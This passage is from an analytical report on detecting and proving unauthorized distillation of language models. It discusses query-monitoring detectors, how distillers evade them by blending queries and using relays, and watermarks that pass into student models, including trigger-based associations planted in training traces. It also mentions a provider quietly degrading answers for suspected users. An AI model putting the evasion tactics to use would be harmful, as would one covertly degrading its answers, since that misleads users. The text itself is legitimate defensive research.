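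PRADA, which Mika Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, became the best-known method for monitoring single accounts. It measured how far each new query was from the account's earlier ones. In normal use, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Extraction attacks at the time used artificial queries spaced to explore the model efficiently, so PRADA flagged an account when its distances stopped fitting the curve. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) concludes that methods like PRADA work well against large numbers of structured queries but may be less effective when an attacker imitates normal use. Someone distilling a language model can send ordinary questions in plain English, so their queries may lack the artificial spacing that PRADA was built to detect.

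Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, examine a batch of traffic instead of an account. Their detector first converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. It then takes a window of 1,500 incoming queries and compares it with samples of past traffic that the provider believes to be innocent. The comparison uses a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

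MMD² = (average similarity within the past sample) + (average similarity within the new window) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average similarity is 0.3 between two ordinary queries, 0.5 between two campaign queries, and 0.3 between a campaign query and an ordinary one. MMD² is then 0.3 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2 for a window that contains only campaign queries, and about zero for a window of ordinary queries. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing many pairs of ordinary samples to see how large MMD² gets by chance, so it needs no examples of distillation.

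Mixing distillation queries with ordinary ones quickly weakens the signal. If the campaign makes up a share ρ of the window, MMD² is multiplied by ρ². At a 5% share, the MMD² of 0.2 in the example falls to 0.0005, which is easily lost in random variation.

The researchers tested the detector on fourteen combinations of attack and normal queries. It flagged every window containing only attack queries, 93.7% of windows with 10% attack queries, and 59.0% of windows with 5%. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of windows without attack queries. Their adapted version of PRADA wrongly flagged 7.3% of windows without attack queries and detected only 49.3% of windows with them, averaged over the different shares of attack queries.

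The 0.3% false-alarm rate is per window, not per customer. A provider that handled 10 million requests a day, none of them for distillation, would have about 6,700 windows and 20 false alarms daily. If a window covers many customers, the provider also can't tell from an alarm which of them caused it.

A bigger reservation is that, for each combination, Liu and colleagues drew the reference sample and the test windows from the same collection of normal queries. Real customers' queries change from week to week with exams, product launches and news, so a detector that compares this week with last month may flag ordinary changes as an attack.

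### A content test on real weeks of traffic

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), Khilar, an independent researcher, tested detectors on a simulated campaign spread across 50 accounts, where the provider had no payment or network data to link them. Khilar took a week's traffic from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with chatbots, treated each anonymised network address as an account, and replaced 50 of those accounts with the campaign's. The campaign's accounts together sent about 1,640 queries a week, and each sent no more than a typical user, so query volume did not distinguish them.

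On this traffic, the MMD test flagged 11.6% of weeks without distillation, although Khilar had set it to flag 1%. It detected 60% of the campaigns that used mathematics problems. The 11.6% rate does not contradict the 0.3% that Liu and colleagues report, because it is a share of weeks and the underlying traffic changes over time. But it suggests that a provider can't assume the laboratory rate will hold on its own service.

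Khilar's own method summarises what each account asked about, compares the summary with the previous four weeks of traffic, and looks for a group of accounts that depart from normal topics in the same direction. It raises an alarm if the group is more unusual than the most unusual innocent groups of past weeks. The main version flagged only 0.7% of innocent weeks.

| Simulated campaign | Khilar's group test | Best monitor of single accounts |
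|---|---|---|
| Generated mathematics problems | 93% | 1% or less |
| Generated programming tasks | 62% | 0% |
| Broad everyday instructions (the Alpaca data set) | 1% | 0% |
| Real users' prompts, chosen at random | 1% | 0% |

The table gives the share of campaigns detected. When Khilar fixed the method and ran it once on 17 later weeks, it detected focused campaigns in 86% to 100% of cases, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. It still detected almost none of the broad campaign. Volume therefore helps reveal the collection of a broad data set, which takes many exchanges but resembles general use, while content helps reveal the collection of a narrow one, which takes few exchanges on a conspicuous topic.

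When the test raised an alarm, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign. But it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's 50 accounts, or roughly 6 to 15. A provider that banned only the flagged accounts would leave most of the campaign's accounts active.

Khilar explains the limit by what innocent users do. A homework deadline can send hundreds of students to the same problem in one evening. A campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most conspicuous innocent group that week. There is a simple bound for the case in which some innocent group behaves exactly like the campaign:

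detection rate ≤ α / π

Here α is the share of innocent weeks in which the provider will accept a false alarm, and π is the probability that such a group appears in a given week. Suppose the group appears in one week out of ten and the provider accepts a false alarm in one week out of a hundred. The provider can then detect at most 10% of campaigns, however good its software, because the group's requests are identical to a campaign's. A test that detected half of the campaigns would also flag half of the innocent groups, raising false alarms in 5% of weeks, five times the accepted rate.

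Khilar found such a group in innocent accounts that ran a well-known benchmark of school mathematics problems. The test flagged them in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as it had flagged mathematics campaigns. Khilar concludes that the test detects a coordinated change of topic, which may or may not be extraction.

Khilar also found that mixing ordinary requests into the campaign accounts cut the detection rate from 85% to between 21% and 24%. A revised version raised it to between 50% and 96% on the later weeks, so this problem is at least partly solvable. Scale is a harder problem for a large provider. The 50 campaign accounts made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in each test. When their share was 2.5% or less, no detector had both a low false-alarm rate and a useful detection rate. On a service with 100,000 active accounts, 50 accounts would be 0.05%.

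A distiller who avoids detection gets less useful training data. Khilar trained a small student model on 3,000 exchanges from each kind of campaign. Exchanges from a detectable campaign raised its score on school mathematics by 10.4 points, while those from campaigns that escaped every detector raised it by at most 4.4 points. But this student lacked the skill to begin with. A developer with a strong base model, like the one behind s1, may lose less by collecting less suitable data.

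### What timing adds

A provider can also ignore the content of requests and look only at their timing. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), a preprint from November, uses the times when each request arrived and when the model finished answering it. In campaign software, a limited number of workers commonly share a larger number of accounts. Each worker is a program that sends a request and waits for the answer before sending another. A piece of code called the dispatcher decides which account each request goes through.

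Because there are fewer workers than accounts, the accounts take turns. The occupancy ratio measures this:

R = Var(N) / Σᵢ Var(Xᵢ)

Xᵢ is the number of requests in progress on account i at a given moment, N is the sum of Xᵢ over the group, and Var is the variance, which measures how much a number fluctuates around its average.

If two accounts are each busy half the time and belong to unconnected people, each has a variance of 0.25. These variances sum to 0.5, which is also the variance of the total number of busy accounts, so R is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. If one worker instead uses both accounts in turn without a break, each account looks the same on its own, with a variance of 0.25. But exactly one account is always busy, so the variance of the total is zero and R is 0. With eight workers that are busy 80% of the time and spread their requests randomly over 40 accounts, R is about 0.2.

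Khilar checked for false alarms using 1.96 million WildChat requests from about 179,000 network addresses. Over six-hour periods, random groups of accounts had an average R of 0.98, and none fell below 0.85. Over one-hour periods, about 30% fell below 0.85, which would be far too many false alarms. The data did not record when users sent their requests, so Khilar had to estimate the start times, which makes this part of the evidence rather weak.

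A public trace from Chutes, a service that runs AI models for its customers, includes both timestamps. Khilar took three separate hours from it, with 2.2 million requests and between 1,611 and 3,069 active accounts in each hour. The trace contains no known distillation campaigns, so Khilar added simulated ones and timed them using real answer durations from the same hour.

The method worked best at extending a list of suspects. Given 20% of a campaign's accounts, it ranked all the others by how well their timing fitted that of the known accounts. Khilar measured the ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. For four common kinds of dispatcher, the AUC reached 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes, across both the Chutes data and an earlier trial on a server that Khilar ran. The content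 test identifies 12% to 31% of a campaign's accounts, so a starting list of 20% is realistic.

An AUC near 1 still leaves errors when most accounts are innocent. At 0.95, a campaign account ranks, on average, below 5% of the unrelated accounts, or 150 out of 3,000. In one trial with 703 accounts, the AUC was 0.97, and 72% of the top n accounts belonged to the campaign, where n is the number of accounts in the campaign. That is accurate enough to choose which accounts to investigate next, but not to ban all n.

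Khilar hid a simulated campaign among all the accounts in each of the three Chutes hours, and a search without a starting list failed to find it in any of them. The same search had worked on simulated users, but real traffic contains more chance patterns. It did find a real group of 46 accounts that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour, almost all to the same model. Random use would have spread the counts much more widely. A later search limited to busy accounts found a similar group of 56. Khilar does not know who ran either group and notes that sharing accounts in this way may be legitimate on such a platform.

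A legitimate company can produce the same pattern. Khilar included a simulated one that used four workers to process a single queue of jobs through ten accounts. The method classified it exactly like a campaign, and from 20% of its accounts it ranked the rest with an AUC of 1.00. If there are c campaigns and b innocent groups of this kind, a search that finds them all has a precision of

c / (c + b)

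With ten innocent groups for every campaign, that is 9%. A provider can rule out many of the innocent groups by checking which accounts share a billing organisation, but resellers and informal teams would remain. Khilar therefore recommends using timing only to follow up on an existing distillation alarm, and never to ban accounts automatically.

Some distillation campaigns are undetectable by timing tests because their timestamps are indistinguishable from those of unconnected customers. Finding no timing pattern therefore does not rule out a campaign.

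### Anthropic's figures for October 2026

Anthropic claims much better results from its own system. On 12 October it said that new safeguards had cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90% to 99%, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. It also said that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts and that the system's false-positive rate was less than 0.1%. Khilar quotes Anthropic as saying that it often banned accounts less than two hours after they began a campaign.

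Anthropic says distillers now extract reasoning tokens at a tenth to a hundredth of the earlier rate. This reduction measures how well Anthropic protects Claude's reasoning, but it is weak evidence about ordinary answers, which distillers can still buy. The count also depends on Anthropic knowing which customers are distillers. If some switched to methods it doesn't recognise, their tokens would disappear from the count just as if they had stopped. Z.AI's reported difficulties with GLM-5.5 are some outside evidence that extraction really fell.

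The false-positive rate is harder to interpret, because neither the Reuters report nor Khilar's paper says what it is a share of. If it is a share of innocent accounts, a provider with 5 million of them would wrongly flag fewer than 5,000. If it is a share of innocent requests, far more customers could be affected. If errors are independent and occur on 0.1% of requests, a customer who makes 1,000 innocent requests has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. People sometimes use the term for the share of flagged cases that are innocent, in which case almost every flag would be correct.

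Anthropic has been more precise about a different safeguard. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June, it estimated that its measures against using the model for AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). These figures are not false-positive rates, because they include everyone affected, whether or not they were misusing the model. But they show that Anthropic can report the shares of both traffic and customers affected, and a verifier should ask for the same figures for distillation detection.

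It should also ask how Anthropic decided which customers were innocent, since the statistics may count a banned customer who never complains as guilty. Even if a provider knew exactly which customers were innocent, it would have to check about 3,000 innocent cases and find no error before it could be reasonably confident that the false-alarm rate was below 0.1%. Sample size also limited Khilar's content study. One version of the test raised no false alarms in 960 trials, but the trials came from only 24 different weeks, so the true rate could have been as high as 12%.

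### When nearly all customers are innocent

Suppose that Anthropic's 0.1% does refer to innocent accounts. Suppose also, using invented figures, that a provider has 5 million accounts and detects 90% of the guilty ones. How much the provider can trust an alarm then depends on how many accounts are guilty.

| Guilty accounts | Guilty and flagged | Innocent and flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
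| 25,000 | 22,500 | 4,975 | 82% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 4,995 | 47% |
| 500 | 450 | about 5,000 | 8% |

The test is equally good in all three rows. The number of innocent accounts it flags hardly changes, because nearly all accounts are innocent, but the number of guilty accounts it can find falls by a factor of fifty. The top row roughly matches the 25,000 accounts in Anthropic's June accusation against Alibaba, and the bottom row is closer to the campaigns that Anthropic says used a few hundred accounts.

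To reach a precision of 90% with 500 guilty accounts, the provider would need a false-positive rate of 0.001%, a hundred times lower. As the provider bans distillers and discourages others, fewer guilty accounts remain, so a growing share of the accounts it flags belong to honest customers.

A second test can help a great deal. If it flags 90% of guilty accounts and 1% of innocent ones, and the provider acts only on accounts that both tests flag, the bottom row becomes 405 guilty accounts and about 50 innocent ones, a precision of 89%. This assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but content and timing tests could both wrongly flag a company that runs a mathematics benchmark through ten accounts. Payment records or the customer's identity are more likely to provide an independent check.

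The provider can also look at groups of accounts instead of single accounts. A group of 450 accounts that use the same rare template and share a few payment cards is easier to distinguish from 5,000 false alarms scattered among unrelated customers. Precision for a whole campaign may therefore be much higher than the figures in the table. Grouping works poorly against a distiller that uses a handful of accounts or shares a relay with thousands of ordinary users.

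How precise a detector must be depends on what happens after it flags an account. A wrongly banned customer can appeal. But according to Help Net Security, the American agencies also suggest that providers send suspected distillers to weaker models or vary their answers without telling them. An innocent customer might then rely on worse answers for months, and a researcher might publish scores for a model nobody else uses. The agencies partly address this by recommending that providers tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes. For a government that wants to accuse another of breaking an agreement, 8% precision would be useless, and even 82% would be too low to base the accusation on one flagged account.

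### The same prompts for different purposes

Even if a provider could identify every customer who collects answers systematically, with no false alarms, it would still have to find out why each one wanted the answers.

Three customers with different purposes could send a model exactly the same 20,000 prompts at the same speed. Each prompt contains a short program and asks the model to find a security flaw and explain how it found it. A government institute might send them to measure how dangerous the model is. A software company might use the answers to train an in-house tool for sorting bug reports, which OpenAI's terms would allow. A military contractor might use the answers to train a system for attacking computer networks. Their prompts could be identical because all three want correct, detailed answers to a wide range of problems.

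Small differences in behaviour do not reliably separate evaluators from distillers. An evaluator often uses a published set of questions, but a distiller repeating s1 could do the same. Evaluators also ask the same question several times to measure how often the model gets it right, but so would a developer that keeps only the correct answers for training, as DeepSeek did.

Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Fable 5. The company planned to quietly degrade the model's answers to prompts that seemed to be "targeting frontier LLM development", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Critics objected that this could hinder academic research. A university group studying how to train language models asks many of the same questions as a competitor and may well run the same code.

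Distillation and ordinary use differ mostly in facts outside the log, such as who the customer is, what it has told the provider and what it later builds. A provider could ask evaluators to register their planned questions and dates in advance, then compare the log with the registration. This would clear many honest customers and leave fewer cases to investigate. But a registered evaluator can keep the answers and train on them a year later, and its log entries would look exactly the same as if it had not.

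## Linking a trained model to its teacher

Query logs rarely show whether a customer trained on the answers, so evidence for the second half of premise 4, the link to a trained model, has to come mostly from the finished student model. A provider has to examine that model for traces of its teacher.

### What a model's behaviour suggests

Soon after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users noticed that it sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT. This doesn't prove that V3 was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, because a language model has no record of its own training. When asked who it is, it gives whatever name its training text makes likely, and a lot of text on the web contains the sentence "I am ChatGPT".

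People have posted ChatGPT's answers on forums, in blogs and in public data sets since late 2022, so any developer that collects web pages also collects some of them. In December 2023, xAI's Grok refused a request by citing OpenAI's policies. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's output and that the company had picked some up by accident. DeepSeek later gave much the same explanation for the OpenAI answers in V3's training data. A distiller could also say this, but the explanation is plausible enough that a model calling itself by another model's name is, on its own, very weak evidence of distillation. A correct name is no evidence against distillation, because a distiller can easily teach its student what to call itself.

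Similar style is also weak evidence. Gudibande and colleagues found that student models quickly learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge, so a resemblance may be evidence about the training text but is almost no evidence of capability. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) argue that such accidental resemblances may support the evidence from a deliberate mark but cannot replace it.

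Shared errors seem to be stronger evidence of a link. Suppose two models both fail the same 100 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. If they chose among the wrong options at random, they would agree on about 33. Agreement on 70 would be far above chance, but other models from the same period might agree on 60, because some wrong answers are tempting and all the developers collected the same mistaken web pages.

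A provider that kept the text of its exchanges could also test whether the suspect model can complete the answers it sold. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) explains that this test is unreliable because models often fail to reproduce text they trained on and sometimes complete text they never saw. Statistical tests of whether a text was in a language model's pretraining data mostly do little better than chance. A small fine-tuning set that the student trains on several times may leave a clearer trace than one page among trillions of pretraining tokens, but the provider would still have to rule out coincidence.

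To detect copying, mapmakers sometimes added a street that did not exist. A rival whose map showed the same street had almost certainly copied theirs. A provider can do something similar with text.

### How a watermark passes to a student

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced a common scheme. Before the teacher writes each token, the provider's software combines the preceding token, or the last few, with a secret key and uses the result to select a fixed fraction of the vocabulary as favoured. It then slightly raises the scores of those tokens. If "big" and "large" would fit equally well and only "big" is favoured, the teacher becomes more likely to write "big". The set of favoured tokens changes with the preceding tokens and looks random to anyone without the key.

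A student trained on watermarked text learns the text's slight preference for favoured tokens. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). Most current work on detecting distillation with watermarks stems from that paper. The student learns the preference even if its developer doesn't know that the watermark exists.

To test a suspect, an auditor sends it prompts and collects its answers. With the key, the auditor can reconstruct the list that applied before each token and count how many of the suspect's tokens were on it. Let γ be the favoured fraction of the vocabulary, T the number of tokens and g the number of favoured ones. A model that never trained on the marked text should produce about γT favoured tokens, and the auditor measures the excess in standard deviations:

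z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

With γ = 0.25 and T = 10,000, a model that was not trained on the teacher's outputs should produce about 2,500 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of about 43.3. If the auditor counts 2,700, then z = 200 / 43.3, or about 4.6. A model that was not trained on those outputs would score that high roughly twice in a million tests.

This calculation treats the tokens as independent, but models repeat stock phrases. A phrase that happens to contain favoured tokens would inflate the count every time it appeared, so auditors count each combination of a token and its context only once. Xu and colleagues also use a more cautious formula, which gives a probability of exp(−8), about 1 in 3,000, for the same count.

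In the example, favoured tokens make up 27% of the text instead of 25%. If the student had inherited only a tenth of that excess, the auditor would need a hundred times as much text, a million tokens, to reach the same z. Researchers in 2026 have therefore tried to make the mark easier for a student to learn, or to find better ways of detecting a faint one.

### Stronger marks and their cost to answers

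A provider can strengthen a watermark by raising the favoured tokens' scores further, but the teacher then writes more odd words and makes more mistakes. Xu and colleagues instead concentrate the change on tokens that a student is likely to learn. They use a small model, the proxy, as a stand-in for the unknown student, and adjust each token's score in proportion to

Δ = q × (F − L)

where q is the probability the proxy gives the token, F is 1 for a favoured token and 0 for any other, and L is the proxy's total probability for all favoured tokens. If L is 0.5, a favoured token with a probability of 0.4 gets an increase of 0.2, while one with a probability of 0.001 gets only 0.0005. The ordinary watermark would raise both by the same amount.

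They compared the two methods on school mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and 3-billion-parameter students. In the most realistic setting, the auditor saw only the student's text, and the student came from a different model family than the proxy. The new method detected 55 of 100 distilled students and the ordinary watermark detected 24, with no false alarms among 100 students trained on unmarked answers. The new method also did better on dialogue and programming.

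The marks in this comparison made the teacher much less accurate. It solved about 67% of the problems with the new marking method and 66% with the ordinary one. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports 89% for the same teacher without a watermark, on a corrected version of the test. The conditions differed, but a loss of around 20 points would drive away most paying customers. Xu and colleagues therefore expect a provider to mark only traffic that it already suspects. The provider would then have to find the campaign through log analysis before the mark could help, and every honest customer it wrongly suspected would get worse answers.

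Ma and colleagues put the mark in the meaning of the text. A second model rewrites some of the teacher's reasoning traces to include an arbitrary association between a secret trigger and a target. A student trained on these traces tends to produce the target when an auditor supplies the trigger. They marked 10% of the traces this way and compared the method with four others, which they tested with 5 and with 20 queries. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama student.

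| Type of mark | Teacher's accuracy | Detection with 5 / 20 queries | False alarms with 5 / 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms in place of some words | 88.8% | 94% / 100% | 76% / 100% |
| Wave pattern in the teacher's probabilities | 69.0% | 1% / 6% | 2% / 16% |
| Favoured tokens | 71.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Message inserted into the text | 88.8% | 77% / 100% | 0% / 2% |
| Association added by rewriting | 91.0% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 2% |

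The synonym method has a high detection rate only because it flags nearly every model. The favoured-token method did badly here partly because an auditor usually needs more text than a few answers provide. On a smaller Qwen student, it reached 88% detection with 20 queries and no false alarms. The rewriting method worked less well on a 3-billion-parameter Llama student, where it detected 55% with 5 queries but 99% with 20.

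Rewriting even made the teacher slightly more accurate. The rewriting model had about 120 billion parameters and the teacher only 7 billion, so it could probably correct some of the teacher's mistakes. A provider of one of the world's strongest models could not count on this improvement, because it would have no stronger model to do the rewriting.

A teacher's habit can also serve as a mark. Yang and colleagues instructed a 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher to end its answers with a question about the user's situation. They then trained students of about 1 billion parameters on its answers to a mixture of everyday, mathematical and programming requests. Across all conditions, they trained 63 students from the Gemma, OLMo and Qwen families. The teacher asked a question in 91% of its answers. The rate was 81% for its Gemma students, 74% for its OLMo students and 41% for its Qwen students,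 compared with 0% to 1.7% for students trained on unmarked answers. When about a fifth of the training examples contained the habit, it appeared in 16% to 32% of the students' answers.

Twenty people talked with marked and unmarked versions of the teacher and rated them on a five-point scale. The marked versions' average ratings were within 0.22 points of the unmarked version's. The sample is small, but a question at the end of an answer plainly does less harm than wrong words in the middle.

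### Reading a faint mark

The remaining approach leaves the watermark weak and improves the test. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, compares the effects that training on different texts would have on a model. The auditor takes a small unmarked model, the probe, and calculates the direction in which training on each text would shift its parameters. The auditor averages these directions over the suspect's answers to about 1,900 prompts, then does the same for text that the teacher generated under the real key and for text generated under each of 999 decoy keys that the provider never used with customers.

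At first all these directions look alike, because they mostly reflect the subject and format of the answers. The auditor therefore removes the 100 directions along which the answers of 43 ordinary models vary most. Finally, it ranks the keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's:

p = (1 + number of decoy keys that match at least as well) / 1,000

If the real key matches best, p is 0.001. If four decoys match better, it is 0.005.

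Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 students for each version of the watermark. The students started from 24 models with 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters and learned from mathematical reasoning traces. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the new test detected 79% of the students when the secret rule depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. Counting favoured tokens detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. The longer rule is harder to detect because each sequence of three tokens is rare, so the student trains on few examples from each list of favoured tokens.

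The watermark in these experiments uses the key to make the teacher's random choices without changing the average probability of each token. Accordingly, it had little effect on quality. Students trained on marked traces did about as well in mathematics as one trained on unmarked traces, and the proportion of traces good enough to use stayed within 8 percentage points. A provider could therefore mark all the output it sells instead of guessing which customers are distillers.

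According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026. The watermark cannot settle the accusations in Anthropic's September report, because the exchanges listed there took place between March and July, so they came from earlier models. It might help with later campaigns, but Chang and colleagues tested four other watermarking schemes, not Anthropic's.

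### False alarms among innocent models

False alarms are a smaller problem when testing models than when testing accounts, because there are fewer models. If a provider tested 200 innocent models at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would most likely accuse none of them.

The published false-alarm rates are less reliable than they look. Xu and colleagues found no false alarms among 100 innocent students, but the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Ma and colleagues tested the same undistilled models repeatedly with different prompts, so their figures are little help in estimating how often a different innocent model would be flagged.

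The rate of 0% to 1.7% in Yang and colleagues' study is a share of answers, not of models. They chose starting models that had not been trained as assistants, since an assistant might already have a habit resembling the mark. Commercial assistants often end their answers with a question for unrelated reasons. An accused developer could say that its designers liked follow-up questions, and there would be no secret key to use as evidence against this claim.

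The false-positive rate of Chang and colleagues' test is mathematically guaranteed only on average over randomly chosen keys, and a provider may use only one key. They checked 1,000 keys on ordinary models with the test set to a false-positive rate of 5%. The typical key had a rate of 4.3%, but the worst had 23% to 26%, depending on the version of the watermark. Chance alone would explain a rate of only about 13.5% for the worst key. Before accusing anyone, a provider should therefore measure its own key's false-positive rate on many models that it knows were not distilled from its own.

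A developer's model can also test positive even if the developer never bought answers from the teacher, because it may have trained on marked text that somebody else published. Scattered web pages are unlikely to cause this. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, detection was no better than chance when 10% or less of the training traces carried the mark, and a few marked pages would make up a far smaller share of a general collection. A public data set of marked reasoning traces is more likely to cause a positive result, because a developer might use it for much of its fine-tuning. A positive result is therefore evidence that a model trained on the teacher's text, but not that its developer collected that text from the teacher.

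### Larger students and further training

The largest student in any of these studies had 8.2 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's V3 is many times larger. But size may not be the main obstacle to detection. Chang and colleagues found that most of the students they missed had failed to learn the task, and concluded that a developer can escape detection only by giving up the capability it wanted.

One of their results makes this doubtful. Students built on Qwen3-8B-Base solved 87% of a set of school mathematics problems, but the test detected only 24% of these students under the three-token rule. The base model may already have been good at mathematics and had little to learn from the traces. A strong base model that needs only a few examples, like the one behind s1, may therefore be hard to link to its teacher for the same reason it is hard to find in a log.

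Detection also depends on the subject of the test questions. Two of the four studies tested their marks only on students that had learned mathematics. Chang and colleagues then questioned 100 such students, again under the three-token rule, and detected 45% of them with new problems from the same mathematical collection but none with programming tasks or ordinary conversation. An auditor therefore needs a good idea of what the student learned from the teacher, and a negative result applies only to the subject of the questions.

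Developers also rarely stop training after distillation. Reinforcement learning did little to weaken the signal, and Chang and colleagues still detected every student at a false-positive rate of 5%. But their reinforcement learning runs were short and changed the students' parameters only about a hundredth as much as further fine-tuning did. We don't know whether the mark would survive months of reinforcement learning at a large company. Further fine-tuning on unmarked text reduced the detection rate under the three-token rule to between 1% and 4%, which is almost no better than guessing at the 1% false-positive rate used.

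Rewording the teacher's answers before training weakens watermarks that depend on token choice. Ma and colleagues found that their association survived rewording, presumably because it lies in the meaning rather than in particular words. They also found that the students lost accuracy. Yang and colleagues reworded only the requests, so their results do not show whether the habit would survive changes to the answers.

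### What the log adds to the test

Chang and colleagues' student models still carried the watermark in their weights after further fine-tuning. When the researchers examined the weights using the exact traces the students had learned from, a test based on favoured tokens detected 95% to 100% of the students at a false-positive rate of 1%. They call this test idealised because an auditor would not normally have the traces.

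A provider with a complete query log might have them, because if it kept the text of the exchanges, it holds a copy of everything it sold to the suspected accounts. Several accused companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, have published the weights of many of their models. For those models, the provider could in principle run the idealised test on each campaign in its log. Xu and colleagues also found much stronger signals when they tested a student on its own training data, even when only a small part of the data carried the mark.

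This gives providers a reason to keep the text of suspicious exchanges as well as the account details, perhaps for years, since a developer may train on old answers. The test would work less well if the developer had discarded or reworded much of the text. It also would not be available for a model that a company offers only through an API.

A provider could also use a separate key for each suspected campaign. If a student carried the key of one campaign and none of the others, its training data must have included text sold to that campaign's accounts. Accidental collection from the web would no longer be a good explanation, although a reseller might have passed the answers on. Changing answers for suspects also complicates using the results as evidence.

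A provider would have strong evidence that a company trained its model on answers the company had collected if it had a log of the campaign, metadata identifying the company behind the accounts, and a model from that company carrying the campaign's key. This would satisfy premise 4 much better than anything the accusers have published.

Linking a student to its teacher still would not show how much the student had gained. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, students built on the small Gemma-2-2B model solved only 11% of the school mathematics problems, yet counting favoured tokens detected 88% of these students under the one-token rule. They had learned the teacher's word choices without learning its mathematics. A verifier concerned about a dangerous capability would have to test for it separately.

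### Models that outsiders cannot query

All of these tests require either the student's answers or its weights. A provider can usually open an account with a commercial rival and send 1,900 prompts, but it cannot query a military system on a closed network.

In the earlier example, a military contractor collects explanations of security flaws to train an attack system. The provider might find the purchase in its log and even identify the contractor. But if the contractor's government said it had only wanted to measure how dangerous the teacher was, the provider would have no model to check that claim against. Even a leaked sample of the system's output might not help, because the system may produce commands and code instead of the long explanations it learned from.

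The government could agree to let inspectors query the system. But the signal appears mainly in the subject the student learned, so the inspectors would have to ask about security flaws, and the answers would reveal how capable the weapon was. Compute monitoring would not expose the weapon's abilities in this way, but it could easily miss a small distillation run.

A civilian model from the same developer might offer an indirect test. If it carried the watermark, the provider could show that the developer had trained at least one model on the answers, though not necessarily the military system. A missing watermark wouldn't settle the question either, because the developer could have used the answers only in the military system.

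## Hidden users and transfers that leave no provider log

Contrary to premise 5, a developer has several comparable ways to distil a model without appearing in a provider's log. In some cases, the provider records the exchange under somebody else's name. In others, no outside company has any record, so even a perfect detector would have nothing to examine.

### Relays, aggregators and cloud platforms

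When a developer buys answers directly from a provider, that provider has a record of the account, the payments and the text exchanged. Buying through an intermediary splits that record. A relay opens accounts with the provider, often under false names, and resells access. An aggregator such as OpenRouter resells access openly, routing developers' requests to hundreds of models. A cloud platform such as Amazon's runs the provider's model on its own servers and bills the customer itself.

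| Route | What the provider can see | What the intermediary can see |
|---|---|---|
| Direct purchase | The customer's account and payments; the text, if kept | – |
| Relay | The relay's accounts; the text, if kept | Who paid the relay; often the text |
| Aggregator | The aggregator's account; the text, if kept | The customer's account and payments |
| Cloud platform | Depends on the contract; often no text | The customer's identity, payments and network data |

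Amazon has told customers of its Bedrock service that the companies whose models it hosts cannot see customers' prompts or the models' answers. Those companies therefore cannot search the traffic for repeated templates or a narrow range of topics. Anthropic says that relay networks spread their requests across its own API and several cloud platforms, so reconstructing a whole campaign would require combining records from competing companies.

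Anthropic could tell that one operator ran the network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with other traffic, but only the relay knew which of its customers had sent each request. A relay sells anonymity, so it has little reason to keep accurate customer names or hand them over. Relays also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, and the provider's log then lists the requests under a company that never sent them.

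SCSP warns that a relay does not prove that every customer behind it is distilling. Anthropic's September report describes one relay account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The report also describes a Chinese app studio that used relays to run thousands of fake profiles on dating apps, which produced about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. That is nearly six times the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Xiaomi, but the purpose was to deceive lonely people, not to train a model. A verifier who counted all relay traffic as distillation would have mistaken this activity for a large distillation campaign.

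Relays also make it harder to identify the developer responsible. Some accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as well. Anthropic does not explain how it divided this traffic, so its total of 151 million exchanges for Alibaba may include some from other developers.

### Requests forwarded from another company's users

Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded requests to Claude from customers who did not know they were using it. One Kimi user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities, and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic says Moonshot passed requests like this one to Claude through accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Moonshot declined to comment,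 DeepSeek did not immediately reply, and Chinese officials accused Anthropic of distorting the facts, according to unwire.hk's *中國 AI 被指一度由 Claude 代答 解放軍重要地點閉路電視 一度流入美國系統* (2026).

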